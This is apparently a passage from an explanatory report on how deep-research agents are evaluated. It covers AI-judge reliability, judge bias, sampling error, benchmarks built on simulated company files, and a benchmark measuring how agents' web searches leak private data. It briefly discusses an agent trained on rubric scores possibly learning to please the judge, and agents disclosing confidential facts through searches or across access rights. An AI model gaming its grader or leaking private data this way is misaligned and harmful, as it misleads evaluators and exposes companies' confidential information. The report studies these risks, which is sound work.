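| Depth of analysis | Compares the report with a baseline report on five aspects, in both orders | 92.5% |
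| Citation accuracy | Opens each cited page and checks that it supports the claims | 87.1% |
| Citation association | Lists claims without a proper citation | 85.9% |
| Consistency | Lists contradictions within the report | 82.0% |

For the last two, a fixed scale converts the number of problems into a score. A report with no contradictions gets 100, one with one or two gets 90, one with three or four gets 80, and so on. The judge no longer has to choose the score, but the scale puts long reports at a disadvantage, because six contradictions lower the score as much in a 30-page report as in a three-page one.

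Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 grade each report separately, and DeepEval averages their scores. Wang and colleagues rejected a third candidate, Claude Sonnet 4, because it often disagreed with the experts. Gemini came closest to the experts in their tests, but *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that GPT-5 came closest on financial research about eight companies. The best judge may therefore depend on the subject.

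The agreement figures are less impressive than they look, and they do not all measure the same thing. For presentation (300 items) and coverage (72 items), an expert first answered alone, then read the judges' answers and reasons and picked the judge or judges that came closest. Wang and colleagues counted a pick of Gemini, GPT-5 or both as agreement. On a yes-or-no question this is an easy test, because when the two judges disagree, one must match the expert. If each judge were right 85% of the time and their mistakes were independent, at least one would be right 1 − 0.15² ≈ 98% of the time. The separate figures for presentation, 95.0% for Gemini and 85.0% for GPT-5, are a better guide.

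The 92.5% for depth comes from 40 comparisons on which the three candidate judges had disagreed, and again the expert saw their reasoning before choosing. On 40 others, where all three judges agreed, the expert reached the same verdict 95% of the time. That result is stronger, though these comparisons were probably easier. For consistency and citation association, people reviewed 128 problems of each type that the judges had flagged. The 82.0% and 85.9% therefore measure precision, the share of flagged problems that reviewers confirmed. Nobody measured how many problems the judges missed.

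People also seem more likely to accept a judge's score than to give the same score themselves. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators read a judge's scores and reasons for 254 RACE criteria and called 97.5% of them reasonable. When Du and colleagues compared RACE with experts' own preferences, the two matched on only 71.3% of pairs. The tasks differ, but a validation study is much more convincing when people grade before seeing the judge's answer.

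### The limit set by human disagreement

Huang and colleagues ran such a study for EverydayBench. Two annotators labelled 90 pairs of a claim and a cited page as matched, partly matched or not matched, and scored 72 rubric components from 1 to 5. The table gives weighted Cohen's kappa, which treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

| | Judge and people | Two people |
|---|---|---|
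| Source support | 0.709 | 0.810 |
| Rubric components | 0.628 | 0.642 |

The judge has room to improve at grading source support. It already agrees with the annotators on rubric components about as well as they agree with each other, and this kind of test can't measure much beyond that level of agreement.

Suppose every criterion has a right answer and two people each find it 85% of the time, with independent mistakes. They will agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of criteria. A judge as good as they are will also agree with each of them 74.5% of the time. A perfect judge will agree with each of them only 85% of the time, because they are wrong on the rest. If the annotators shared some mistakes, a judge that had learned those mistakes could score higher than a perfect one. Researchers can raise the 85% limit by having several people grade each item and discuss their differences, but only where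 a right answer exists, since two readers who want different things from a report may never agree.

The limit is uncertain in small studies. When Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol as an alternative judge, its average kappa with the two annotators on rubric components was 0.66, above the 0.570 between the annotators themselves. Most of that gap arose because the annotators agreed with each other less than before.

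Experts agree even less about whole reports. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked reports on computer science questions three at a time, with ties allowed. They agreed with each other on 55.0% of comparisons, and an AI judge's scores agreed with them on 51.6%. In Du and colleagues' study, the experts agreed with each other on 68.4% of pairs, slightly less often than RACE agreed with them. A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other if it follows their average opinion while each expert adds preferences of their own. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes the same pattern, with a judge that matched the majority of five experts on eight of ten pairs of reports. With only ten pairs, though, random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

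An AI judge is more useful for ranking agents than for choosing between two reports, because some of its mistakes cancel out over many tasks. Hwang and colleagues found a Kendall's tau of 0.25 between the judge and the experts on individual reports. Tau was 0.40 or higher for the six systems' average scores, depending on the calculation.

### What rubrics add

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how much a rubric helps AI judges grade long documents in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. On 200 Chinese reports from DeepResearch Bench (Du et al.), judges matched the experts' preferences on about 38% to 60% of pairs without a rubric and 69% to 72% with one. Part of the gain may come from how ties are scored. A tie counts as an error unless the experts also called one, and a judge is less likely to produce ties when it adds up scores on many criteria.

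The rubric nearly erased the differences between models, raising GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, from 38% to 69%. But when Chen and colleagues had other experts grade 640 new reports, judges with a rubric matched people on only 35% to 57% of pairs, and GPT-4o-mini scored lowest. A judge and method that work well on one benchmark's reports may therefore not work on another's.

Evidence from outside the report also helps judges catch errors. Huang and colleagues planted 472 errors in agents' work, such as a changed price or a citation to the wrong page. EverydayBench's full judge, which checks the cited pages first, caught 90.7% of them. A judge with only the rubric caught 83.1%, and one with a single general prompt caught 80.7%. The gap was widest for changed values, of which the full judge caught 85.8% and the rubric-only judge 67.5%. The full judge also raised false alarms on 14 of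 120 unaltered claims (11.7%). Huang and colleagues did not run the simpler judges on unaltered claims, so those judges' false alarm rates are unknown.

The simpler judges also gave higher and less consistent scores. On the same 50 saved runs, the average score was 61% from the general prompt, 67% from the rubric alone and 50% from the full judge. When the same run was graded five times, the standard deviation of its scores was typically 4.5 points with the general prompt, 2.6 with the rubric alone and 1.4 with the full judge.

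### Formatting, model families and length

If an agent adds headings and bullet points to the battery report without changing a word of its content, an AI judge may prefer the new version. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type. Four models strongly favored Markdown, with a bias of 0.40 to 0.76 on the study's scale, compared with 0.10 for GPT-4o. The order of the two answers had an effect of at most 0.04. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred Markdown 57% of the time, and the four models 73% to 97%. The study did not test long research reports, where headings may help readers, so the bias could be smaller there.

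Judges may also favor models from their own family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions without being told who wrote them. Judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families ranked them. A rubric made little difference to how much judges favored answers they had written themselves, which was 1.22 positions with five criteria and 1.26 without any.

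*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no such preference. Judges running on GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 graded answers from both models, and each judge's average scores for the two differed by about 0.01 or less on a scale of 0 to 1. This may be because the study had only one model from each family, or because a slight preference can move an answer a full place in a forced ranking but has less effect on a score against fixed criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) supports the second explanation. Self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they applied a rubric, although it persisted even with objective criteria. Using a panel of judges from five model families reduced it.

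AI judges may have favored their own models in LiveResearchBench, where the three systems with the highest averages all ran on GPT-5, one of the two judges. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, the other judge, had the lowest average of the 17 systems, so any such bias was too weak to keep it out of last place. Evaluators can check for this bias by publishing each judge's scores separately. If GPT-5 ranks agents that run on GPT-5 higher than Gemini does, readers have reason to be cautious.

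The evidence on whether longer reports get better grades is mixed. Longer reports satisfied more criteria in ResearchRubrics, but long answers had no advantage in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*. Neither result shows how judges treat a long, repetitive research report.

### Training toward the judge

Training on rubric scores, as in *Dr.Credit*, can reward an agent for whatever the judge scores highly. Zhu and colleagues based 70% of the reward for a finished report on an AI judge's rubric verdicts and 5% on length, up to a cap. The reports grew longer during training.

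The agent was trained with an open-weight Qwen model as the judge, but the gains also appeared with a different judge. When Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the reports on DeepResearch Bench (Du et al.), the small model's score rose from 28.8 to 46.1. The agent is therefore unlikely to have learned only one judge's quirks. It could still have learned to produce features that judges in general reward, such as Markdown, and Zhu and colleagues did not test for this. A direct test would have people compare reports from before and after training without knowing which is which. If the judge's scores rose but people saw no improvement, the agent would have learned to raise its scores without writing better reports.

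### When the judge changes

Developers replace judge models every few months, so scores on a benchmark can change even if the tasks and the web do not. Three papers from 2026 report these RACE scores for their own systems on DeepResearch Bench (Du et al.):

| Source | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Choubey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Early* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1 |
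| *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* | GPT-5.5 | 55.3 |

Zhu and colleagues' model is small and would probably score lowest with any judge, but the 1.9-point gap between the other two could come entirely from the judges. Even a single table can mix scores from different sources. Zhu and colleagues disclose that they graded their own agent themselves but copied the scores for OpenAI's, Google's and Perplexity's agents from another paper, so their agent's 46.1 can't be fairly compared with OpenAI's 46.9.

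A change of judge may have raised scores on the benchmark's leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the recommended judge early in the year, according to *FS-Researcher* (2026). In January, *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026) listed leaderboard scores of 40.5 for Perplexity's agent and 38.2 for Grok's. On the September leaderboard, with GPT-5.5 as the judge, their scores were 43.1 and 41.2. If the reports were the same, the new judge added 2.6 points to Perplexity's score and 3.0 to Grok's.

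The remedy is to save the reports and grade them with both judges, keeping the criteria and reference reports fixed. Suppose an evaluator does this for an old and a new agent:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent's saved reports | 45 | 48 |
| New agent's reports | 49 | 50 |

Comparing last year's published score of 45 with this year's 50 suggests a gain of 5 points, but the gain is 4 points under the old judge and 2 under the new one. The evaluator should publish both judges' figures, because subtracting a fixed 3 points from every new score would assume that the new judge scores every agent 3 points higher than the old one does. If the two judges ranked the agents differently, people would have to grade a sample of the reports.

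For its official leaderboard, DeepResearch Bench II regraded public reports with GPT-5.5, but had to leave out reports available only as PDFs and ignore embedded images. Evaluators who may want to regrade reports with future judges should save them in a form those judges can read, along with any cited pages the judges will need to check.

### Sampling error

Even a perfect judge would leave the random error that comes from the choice of tasks. Suppose an agent averages 0.55 on 100 tasks, and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.25:

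standard error = standard deviation / √(number of tasks) = 0.25 / √100 = 0.025

A 95% margin is about twice that, so the agent's average on all such tasks probably lies between 0.50 and 0.60.

Suppose a second agent averages 0.51. If the two agents had faced different sets of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.025² + 0.025²) ≈ 0.035 and the margin of error about 0.07, so the lead of 0.04 could easily be chance.

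If both agents face the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract one score from the other on each task and average the differences. A hard task lowers both scores, so much of the variation cancels out. With r as the correlation between the two agents' scores:

standard deviation of the differences = 0.25 × √(2 × (1 − r))

If r is 0.8, this is 0.158, so the standard error falls to 0.016 and the margin to 0.031. The lead of 0.04 is now larger than the margin, with no extra runs.

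Repeated runs reduce the variation that comes from an agent searching or writing differently each time. Suppose this variation accounts for 60% of the variance in the differences, and the rest comes from each agent being better at some tasks than others.

| Design | Standard error of the lead | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Different 100 tasks for each agent, one run | 0.035 | 0.069 |
| Same 100 tasks, one run | 0.016 | 0.031 |
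| Same 100 tasks, five runs | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Same 400 tasks, one run | 0.008 | 0.015 |

Running each task five times reduces the margin, but more runs cannot bring it below 0.020 on 100 tasks. Using four times as many tasks helps more and needs fewer runs in total, although somebody has to write the tasks. Grading the same saved report several times takes less work than either, but it reduces only the judge's randomness and not a preference for Markdown, which affects every grading.

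Meituan's agent led ChatGPT's by 0.30 points on the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench (Du et al.). That lead would exceed the 95% margin of error only if the differences between the two agents' scores on each task had a standard deviation below about 1.5 points. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* does not claim that the lead is statistically significant.

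## How are agents tested on a company's private data?

The bicycle maker can find the amended battery rule on the regulator's site, but not the cost of complying with it. The cost depends on how many unlabelled chargers are in its warehouse, what its supplier charges for new labels and which deliveries the sales team has already promised. These details may be in a spreadsheet, an email and a chat, so an agent that searches only the web has to leave them out or guess.

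Researchers can seldom publish a benchmark made from a company's private files. The usual reason, given in *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026), is that company collections often contain private, proprietary and compliance-sensitive information. A company can test agents on its own files, but outsiders cannot repeat the test.

Most published benchmarks use an invented company instead of a real one. Language models write its emails, chats and spreadsheets, but the designers choose the facts in them and so know what a good report should include. Because the facts are invented, models also can't have memorized the answers, unless they were trained on the published files. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a closed-book control, in which models answered questions about a simulated software company, HERB,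 without seeing its files. GPT-4o scored zero on three of the four kinds of question, although it had generated the data.

### How ServiceNow builds a task

*DRBench* (2025), from the software company ServiceNow and several Canadian universities, combines simulated company files with the public web. Its 100 tasks cover ten fields, such as sales, compliance and cybersecurity, at three invented companies: a supermarket chain, an online healthcare provider and a maker of electric cars. In one task, a regulatory affairs manager at the supermarket chain, Lee's Market, asks how the company can use FSMA 204, an American rule on tracing food, to improve food safety and customer trust.

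The ServiceNow team builds each task in five stages. Language models propose the material, and people select, correct or spot-check it.

1. Company and employee. A model writes a profile of the company and of the employee who will read the report.
2. Public source. The team looks for dated articles in journals and industry reports, which it expects to stay the same. Annotators choose one page, and a model extracts findings from it. In the food task, one finding is that grocers must track lot codes for high-risk foods.
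3. Question. A model proposes broad questions that the page answers only in part, and annotators choose and refine one.
4. Internal findings. A model invents facts about the company that would improve the answer, such as that 85% of its suppliers of high-risk food already comply. It also invents distractors, which are plausible facts that do not help to answer the question.
5. Files. A model outlines a document, email or chat, inserts a finding or a distractor, and fills the rest with realistic but irrelevant text. Annotators check samples for errors and contradictions.

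The 100 tasks have 1,093 known findings in total. The 15 tasks that the paper describes most fully have at least two distractors for every relevant internal finding.

Agents access the files through working applications: Nextcloud for shared documents, Mattermost for chat, Roundcube for email and FileBrowser for the files on the employee's own computer. An agent can use these applications in a browser or query them directly with software.

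The answer key can still become outdated, since one known finding in the food task is that grocers are working toward a January 2026 deadline.

### Four scores and their harmonic mean

The main results come from reports in the form of a list of findings with citations. An AI judge, GPT-4o, gives each report four scores:

- Insight recall is the share of the task's known findings, public and internal, that appear in the report.
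- Distractor avoidance is 1 minus the share of the task's distractors that appear in the report.
- Factuality is the share of the report's findings that their cited sources support. The judge reads the five most relevant passages of each source. A finding without a citation, or with an invented source, counts as unsupported.
- Report quality is the average of six ratings from 1 to 10, for depth, relevance, fit with the employee's role, coherence, freedom from contradictions and completeness.

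Factuality here means citation support, not truth.

An agent could reach perfect insight recall by copying every file into its report. To prevent this, the judge counts only the first *k* findings:

k = number of known findings + 5

The judge reads five more findings than the task has known ones, so in the food task, which has six, it reads the first 11 in the report. A known finding listed twelfth earns no credit. A useful finding that is missing from the key also earns no credit, and it takes up one of the 11 places. The ServiceNow team concedes that the cap limits how well the benchmark can measure useful discoveries. The five extra places also give more leeway in small tasks, since they nearly double the allowance for a task with six known findings but add only a quarter to one with 20.

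ServiceNow combines the four scores in a harmonic mean. Its own agent, running on GPT-5, scored 36.52 for insight recall, 72.11 for factuality, 93.22 for distractor avoidance and 93.41 for report quality:

harmonic mean = 4 / (1/36.52 + 1/72.11 + 1/93.22 + 1/93.41) ≈ 63.8

The ordinary average would be 73.8. Ten more points of insight recall would raise the total to 70.4, while a perfect score for report quality would raise it only to 64.5.

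### Well-written reports with missing findings

These are results for four of the models that ServiceNow tested in its agent in 2025, without a separate planning step:

| Model | Insight recall | Factuality | Distractor avoidance | Report quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5 | 72.1 | 93.2 | 93.4 | 63.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.6 | 68.4 | 94.9 | 84.1 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | 16.2 | 61.4 | 95.9 | 89.9 | 40.2 |
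| GPT-4o-mini | 11.9 | 42.2 | 95.8 | 81.1 | 30.6 |

GPT-4o missed five out of six known findings and still scored 89.9 for report quality. Completeness is one of the six qualities that the judge rates, so the judge evidently did not detect most of the omissions. A company that read only such a report would not notice them either.

A high distractor avoidance score is also weak evidence of a good report, since a blank report would score 100. GPT-5, which found the most, avoided slightly fewer distractors than the three weaker models.

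Some agents found the right number but left out its context. One planted fact was that 85% of Lee's Market's transactions were linked to loyalty accounts as of the second quarter of 2024. An agent running on Llama 3.1 405B reported the 85% without the date and got no credit, while GPT-5 included the date and got full credit. This grading is strict, but an undated figure is of limited use to a manager who needs to know whether it is still current.

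ServiceNow also gave agents the files directly, without the applications. Insight recall rose from 36.5 to 38.9 for GPT-5 and from 22.6 to 31.0 for DeepSeek-V3.1, so the applications were a much bigger obstacle for the weaker model. ServiceNow reports results for commercial products only in this setup. OpenAI's deep research agent did best, but it found only 42.0% of the known findings even without having to operate the applications.

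Agents that had to use a browser did far worse. One running on GPT-4.1 recovered 1.1% of the known findings, because it kept clicking on the wrong files or repeating clicks that had no effect. Newer models may well operate a browser better.

### The public half of the task

When ServiceNow's agent used its most detailed planning method, none of the nine models tested found any of the known public findings. GPT-5 found 59.7% of the internal findings but none of the public ones. In the food task, agents searched for phrases such as "food safety best practices" instead of FSMA 204, the rule named in the question. The ServiceNow team concludes that agents fail to detect when the company's files lack necessary information.

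That explanation fits the searches, but the answer key is probably also part of the reason every model scored zero. All the public findings for a task come from one page that the annotators chose. In the food task, one of these findings is about the views of two regional grocers, Lunds & Byerlys and Raley's. An agent could read the official text of FSMA 204, explain it correctly and still miss that finding. The agents did not recover the chosen article's points, but they may still have learned something useful from the web.

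To validate the judge's decisions on insight recall, ServiceNow had four people check 264 findings from agents' reports against the answer key. They agreed with the judge on 91.3%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.683. This implies about 73% agreement by chance, which is likely if most findings match nothing in the key. On a subset of 15 tasks, replacing GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge changed insight recall by less than one point for each of five models, and report quality by up to 2.2 points. The reliability of AI judges is a wider problem, but matching a short finding to a key is one of their easier jobs.

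### Larger collections and missing answers

A task in ServiceNow's *DRBench* has about ten files, whereas an employee's real question may concern any of several hundred thousand. HERB is closer to that scale, with 39,190 items from a simulated software company of 530 employees, including chat messages, meeting transcripts, documents and code changes. Its questions have short answers, such as the names of everyone who reviewed a product plan, some of whom gave feedback in a chat and others in a meeting.

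Choubey and colleagues wrote the questions first and then simulated the work that would produce the evidence. In 2025, the best system, an agent running on GPT-4o, averaged 32.96 out of 100. To see why scores were so low, they gave the models less and less material to search. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| What the model had | Average score |
|---|---|
| A search tool for the whole collection | 25.4 |
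| A search tool for the relevant product's items | 41.9 |
| All of that product's items at once | 76.6 |
| Only the items that contained the evidence | 85.8 |

Finding the evidence was the main difficulty, since the model could usually work out the answer once it had it. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern on BrowseComp-Plus, which uses public pages. Choubey and colleagues examined 50 of the GPT-4o agent's attempts and found that it tended to rely on the first search result instead of looking further.

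HERB also has 699 questions that the files cannot answer, such as a request for links to competitors' demonstrations when nobody at the company has discussed competitors. Agents recognized between 6% (o4-mini) and 64% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of these questions as unanswerable. The GPT-4o agent, which had the best average on the answerable questions, recognized only 23%. A system that declined every question would get 100%, so these figures should be read alongside accuracy on the answerable questions.

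For *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 500,000 documents for an invented AI company, Redwood Inference. Most of the researchers work at Onyx, which makes search software for companies. More than three quarters of the documents are chat messages and emails, and only about 5,000 are pages from Redwood's internal wiki. The researchers moved some documents to the wrong folders and made near-duplicates that differ in particular facts.

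The 500 questions test ten abilities, including resolving a conflict between documents and recognizing that an answer is missing. Sun and colleagues compared three ways of searching, all with GPT-5.4 writing the answers. All three systems recognized all 20 unanswerable questions. GPT-5.4 may be better at this than the models tested on HERB, or the questions may be easier. Also, with only 20 questions, a system that recognizes 86% of unanswerable questions would still get all 20 right about 5% of the time. Questions that required every relevant document were the hardest, with 35% to 40% answered correctly.

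With 500,000 documents, the designers cannot be sure of the answer key, because another document may answer a question as well as the intended one does. Sun and colleagues therefore had AI judges review documents found by all three search systems, and they plan to correct the key in later versions.

### Public search alone or with internal search

Salesforce has tested agents on real internal data. In *Don't Stop Early*, which appeared a year after HERB, Choubey and colleagues had agents write reports to prepare salespeople for meetings with ten customers. The agents used either web search alone or web search plus Salesforce's customer records, internal documents and chat messages.

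The scoring checklist has 124 questions that a salesperson might need answered. Three experienced account executives reviewed the candidate questions and suggested others. Coverage is the average score on the checklist, from 1 for no answer to 5 for a complete one. An answer counts as highly actionable if it scores 4 or 5.

| System | Coverage, public search | Coverage, with internal search | Highly actionable answers, public search | Highly actionable answers, with internal search |
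|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce's agent, GPT-4.1 | 3.99 | 4.31 | 71.9% | 82.1% |
| Salesforce's agent, GPT-5.1 | 3.70 | 4.01 | 64.6% | 72.6% |
| DeerFlow | 3.30 | 3.54 | 49.8% | 57.6% |
| Open Deep Research | 3.18 | 3.41 | 46.4% | 54.8% |

Internal search raised the share of highly actionable answers by 8 to 10 percentage points for every system. Readability hardly changed, so a test of writing quality would not have shown the benefit.

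How an agent worked mattered more than whether it had access to internal data. Salesforce's agent, using only public search, beat DeerFlow and Open Deep Research even when they had both public search and internal data. The checklist may exaggerate this effect, because nearly half of the candidate questions came from an analysis of existing agents' reports, which could favor facts that such agents find easily.

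Salesforce also scored how well the reports used internal information, on a scale from 0 to 1. The GPT-4.1 agent scored 0.89 with internal search and 0.55 without it. Without internal search, the agent couldn't see the company's records, so the 0.55 must come from details that were public or that it guessed. The score therefore reflects more than internal research, though the increase is still informative.

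### Companies' own facts change too

Sutradhar and colleagues criticize ServiceNow's benchmark because its files never change or contradict each other. In a real company, someone might announce a decision in an email, revise it in a meeting and reverse it a month later. A test on fixed, consistent files cannot show whether an agent would follow the latest decision.

*SynthCorp*, by Zhang, Garg and colleagues at Google (2026), simulates such changes. (A different team built LiveNewsBench.) In its simplest example, a coffee shop starts recording customers' choice of milk on the third day. This leaves an old copy of the sales table, a current table with no milk data for the first two days, and a memo explaining the change. On the tenth day, a new policy makes staff drinks free. To analyze sales of oat-milk drinks, an agent has to choose the right table and apply the right policy.

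Zhang and colleagues generated 256 data-analysis tasks for seven simulated businesses. In 64% of the tasks, the files or glossary also contain an outdated version of a fact that the agent needs. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 54.6% correctly with only the database structure, 71.2% with one retrieved document and 86.6% with a full set of search tools. Outdated statements alone do not prevent a strong model from completing most tasks correctly when it can search the documents.

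Agents can still fail on questions about a past date. One task asks how many members a loyalty program had at its Bronze level on August 21, 2026. Five days after that date, the simulated company reassigned members to different levels and overwrote the main table, so an agent has to use a separate history table to find the correct answer, 826. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 880, the number in the overwritten table, in all 12 runs.

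The first draft of the answer key contained the same mistake. AI reviewers found it by comparing the key with SynthCorp's hidden log of every simulated event. A person who saw only the final database could easily have approved 880. This is a strong reason to simulate a company's history instead of generating its files all at once.

### Private and public tests compared

| | Public web | Simulated company |
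|---|---|---|
| Known ground truth | Experts have to research the answer and may miss part of it | Designers plant the answer, though other files may support a different one |
| Control over change | Pages change without warning | Designers choose when facts change and can keep a log |
| Access rights | Paywalls and blocks keep some agents out | Each employee should see only certain files |
| File formats | Mostly web pages and PDFs | Also spreadsheets, slides, emails, chats and databases |
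| Missing information | Nobody can easily prove that an answer is absent | Designers can leave out the answer on purpose |
| Reader's role | Often a general reader | An employee with a particular job |
| Realism | The sources are real | Language models write most of the files |

Access rights are the biggest gap in the tests of private data described here. The bicycle maker's finance director may be allowed to see a supplier's confidential prices while a warehouse manager is not. An agent that puts those prices in the manager's report has disclosed confidential information, even if the prices are correct. ServiceNow's four scores do not penalize this, and Salesforce did not implement access permissions in its experiment. An agent can also disclose private facts to outsiders through its web searches, a risk that the benchmark MosaicLeaks measures.

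Realism is harder to assess, because researchers seldom have real files for comparison. Sutradhar and colleagues generated four sets of emails, each covering a project of about four months. They wrote the questions and answers first, so that the emails could add detail without changing the answers. Agents running on GPT-5.4 included about 43% to 50% of the expected content in long answers and 60% to 67% in short ones. The team says it did not measure how closely the emails resemble real company data, so a low score may come partly from quirks of generated email.

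Sun and colleagues compared the simulated collection with Onyx's own files by measuring how similar each document was to its ten closest neighbors, since a search engine more easily confuses documents that are alike. The average similarity was 0.83 in both collections, compared with 0.69 in BrowseComp-Plus. But documents on different subjects were more alike in the simulation (0.50) than at Onyx (0.36). One reason is that language models rarely write the off-topic remarks and misunderstandings that are common in real chats. The comparison also covers only one real company, in the same industry as the invented one.

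For SynthCorp, Zhang and colleagues compared a simulated bank with records from a real Czech bank. Weekends accounted for 28.3% of transactions in the simulation and 29.1% at the real bank, but the mix of transaction types was quite different. They argue that realistic values matter less than realistic relationships between tables and documents, which is reasonable for tasks about choosing the right source. None of these comparisons shows that an agent's score in a simulated company predicts its score in a real one.

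### What a public-web score predicts

A large gap between models on public tasks can carry over to company work. *Don't Stop Early* compares GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 when each has only a web search tool. On DeepResearch Bench (Du et al.), GPT-4.1 scored 29.3 and GPT-5.1 scored 51.5. On the sales task, 3.4% of GPT-4.1's answers were highly actionable, compared with 51.9% of GPT-5.1's.

A smaller gap on a public benchmark did not carry over to company data. Inside Salesforce's agent, GPT-5.1 led GPT-4.1 by 53.4 to 47.0 on DeepResearch Bench (Du et al.), but GPT-4.1 led by 82.1% to 72.6% on the sales task. Choubey and colleagues explain that the sales report follows a fixed template, and GPT-5.1 sometimes added material outside it. The sales task covered only ten customers, so part of the reversal could be chance. Even so, a lead of a few points on a public leaderboard is a weak reason to choose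 an agent for a routine company report.

The best search method may also differ for private data. On the public pages of BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 did much better when the search engine matched documents by meaning instead of by words. In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, matching by words gave 68.8% correct answers and matching by meaning gave 51.4%. The two tests used different models to match by meaning, so their results are not directly comparable. Sun and colleagues suggest that such models learn mostly from public text and have seen few project code names, internal abbreviations and support tickets.

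Public scores are therefore useful for ruling out agents that search poorly or cite carelessly. But public tests seldom check whether an agent picks the current version of an internal policy, admits that the files lack an answer or respects an employee's access rights, so the scores are little help in predicting those behaviors.

To test these abilities, the bicycle maker could take 30 questions that its staff have already answered and give the agent the files as they were when the staff answered. It should add some questions that the files cannot answer and some whose answers changed later, and run the agent under the accounts of employees with different access rights. If scores on the 30 questions had a standard deviation of 0.25, the margin of error for an agent's average would be about 0.09. That is small enough to detect a serious weakness, but often too large to tell which of two good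 agents is better.

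## How is it measured whether an agent's web searches reveal private data?

The bicycle maker's 30 questions would test whether an agent finds the right facts in the company's files, but not whether it leaks them. For example, the agent might read in an internal spreadsheet that 12,000 chargers in the warehouse lack the new label, then search the web for the cost of relabelling 12,000 e-bike chargers. That search would reveal the figure to the search provider and to anyone who can read the provider's logs.

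An agent can also reveal a secret without typing it. Suppose a company's agent searches for the fines for selling unlabelled chargers, then for the cost of scrapping a large stock of them, and then for competitors of the company's supplier. Any one of these searches could come from a student or a recycling firm. But if one account makes all three within ten minutes, they suggest that the company has a stock it cannot legally sell and may drop its supplier. This is the mosaic effect, in which pieces of information that are harmless on their own become revealing when combined. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to intelligence analysis, where unclassified details can add up to a classified fact.

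Commercial products carry this risk too. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use information from a conversation that uses connected apps to write a web search, although some sources restrict web access. OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research* suggests doing the public research first, then giving the agent the private data with web search switched off. This prevents leaks through searches, but only works if the agent can plan its public research without seeing the private data.

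### Public questions that depend on private answers

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of tasks whose private and public parts mostly cannot be solved separately. It uses the simulated company files from ServiceNow's DRBench and the fixed collection of public pages from BrowseComp-Plus. It does not reuse DRBench's tasks unchanged, because an agent can solve their private and public parts separately. In the food safety task, for example, an agent can look up FSMA 204 without knowing anything about Lee's Market, so it has little reason to put the company's figures into a search.

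Each of the 1,001 tasks in MosaicLeaks is a chain of two to seven short questions, in which later questions build on earlier answers. In one example, the agent first learns from the company's files that traffic at Lee's Market grew by 15% in 2020. It must then find the year in which Instagram's content share was 15%, so it has to search public pages for a number it learned from a private file. Of the chains, 790 need both company files and public pages, 207 need only company files and four need only public pages.

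A language model wrote the questions. To test each link between documents, it also wrote two or three trial web searches, and the researchers dropped the question if none of these searches contained the linking detail. Two of the researchers then reviewed the 1,761 chains that passed the automatic filters and rejected 760. Because the filter favors questions likely to make an agent leak private data, the results do not measure how often agents leak it in ordinary work.

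### Three levels of leakage

A language model acts as an outside observer, such as a search provider. It receives the agent's web searches in order, but not the company's files, the agent's reasoning or its final answer. To check the observer's guesses, Gurung and colleagues used StepFun-3.5-Flash to extract 3,686 private facts from the files. The same model serves as the observer and, in separate calls, as the judge.

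| Level | What the observer tries to do | Example of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Research intent | Guess which questions the agent is researching | It guesses that the agent wants the traffic growth at Lee's Market |
| Answers to private questions | Answer given questions about the company's files | Asked for the growth in 2020, it answers 15% |
| Unprompted true claims | State private facts without being given a question | It claims that traffic at Lee's Market grew by 15% in 2020 |

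Unprompted claims are the most serious leak because the observer infers what the searches reveal without being told what to look for. The middle level somewhat overstates the danger because the question directs the observer to a connection it might otherwise have missed.

The headline leakage rate is the share of chains in which the observer gets at least one answer or claim fully or partly right. Revealing only the research intent does not count toward it. The separate rates for answers and claims count only full matches, so the headline rate can be higher than their sum.

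### Leakage and privacy instructions

Gurung and colleagues tested six open models with and without an added instruction. In the instruction, they warned the agent that outsiders might see its web searches and asked it not to reveal company information in them. A chain counts as solved only if every answer in it is right.

| Model | Chains solved | Leakage | Chains solved, with instruction | Leakage, with instruction |
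|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.6% | 9.7% | 60.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.4% | 42.9% | 58.3% | 34.8% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 51.4% | 39.6% | 51.6% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.7% | 34.0% | 44.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4% | 33.4% | 50.1% | 27.2% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 15.2% | 19.1% | 25.6% | 17.9% |

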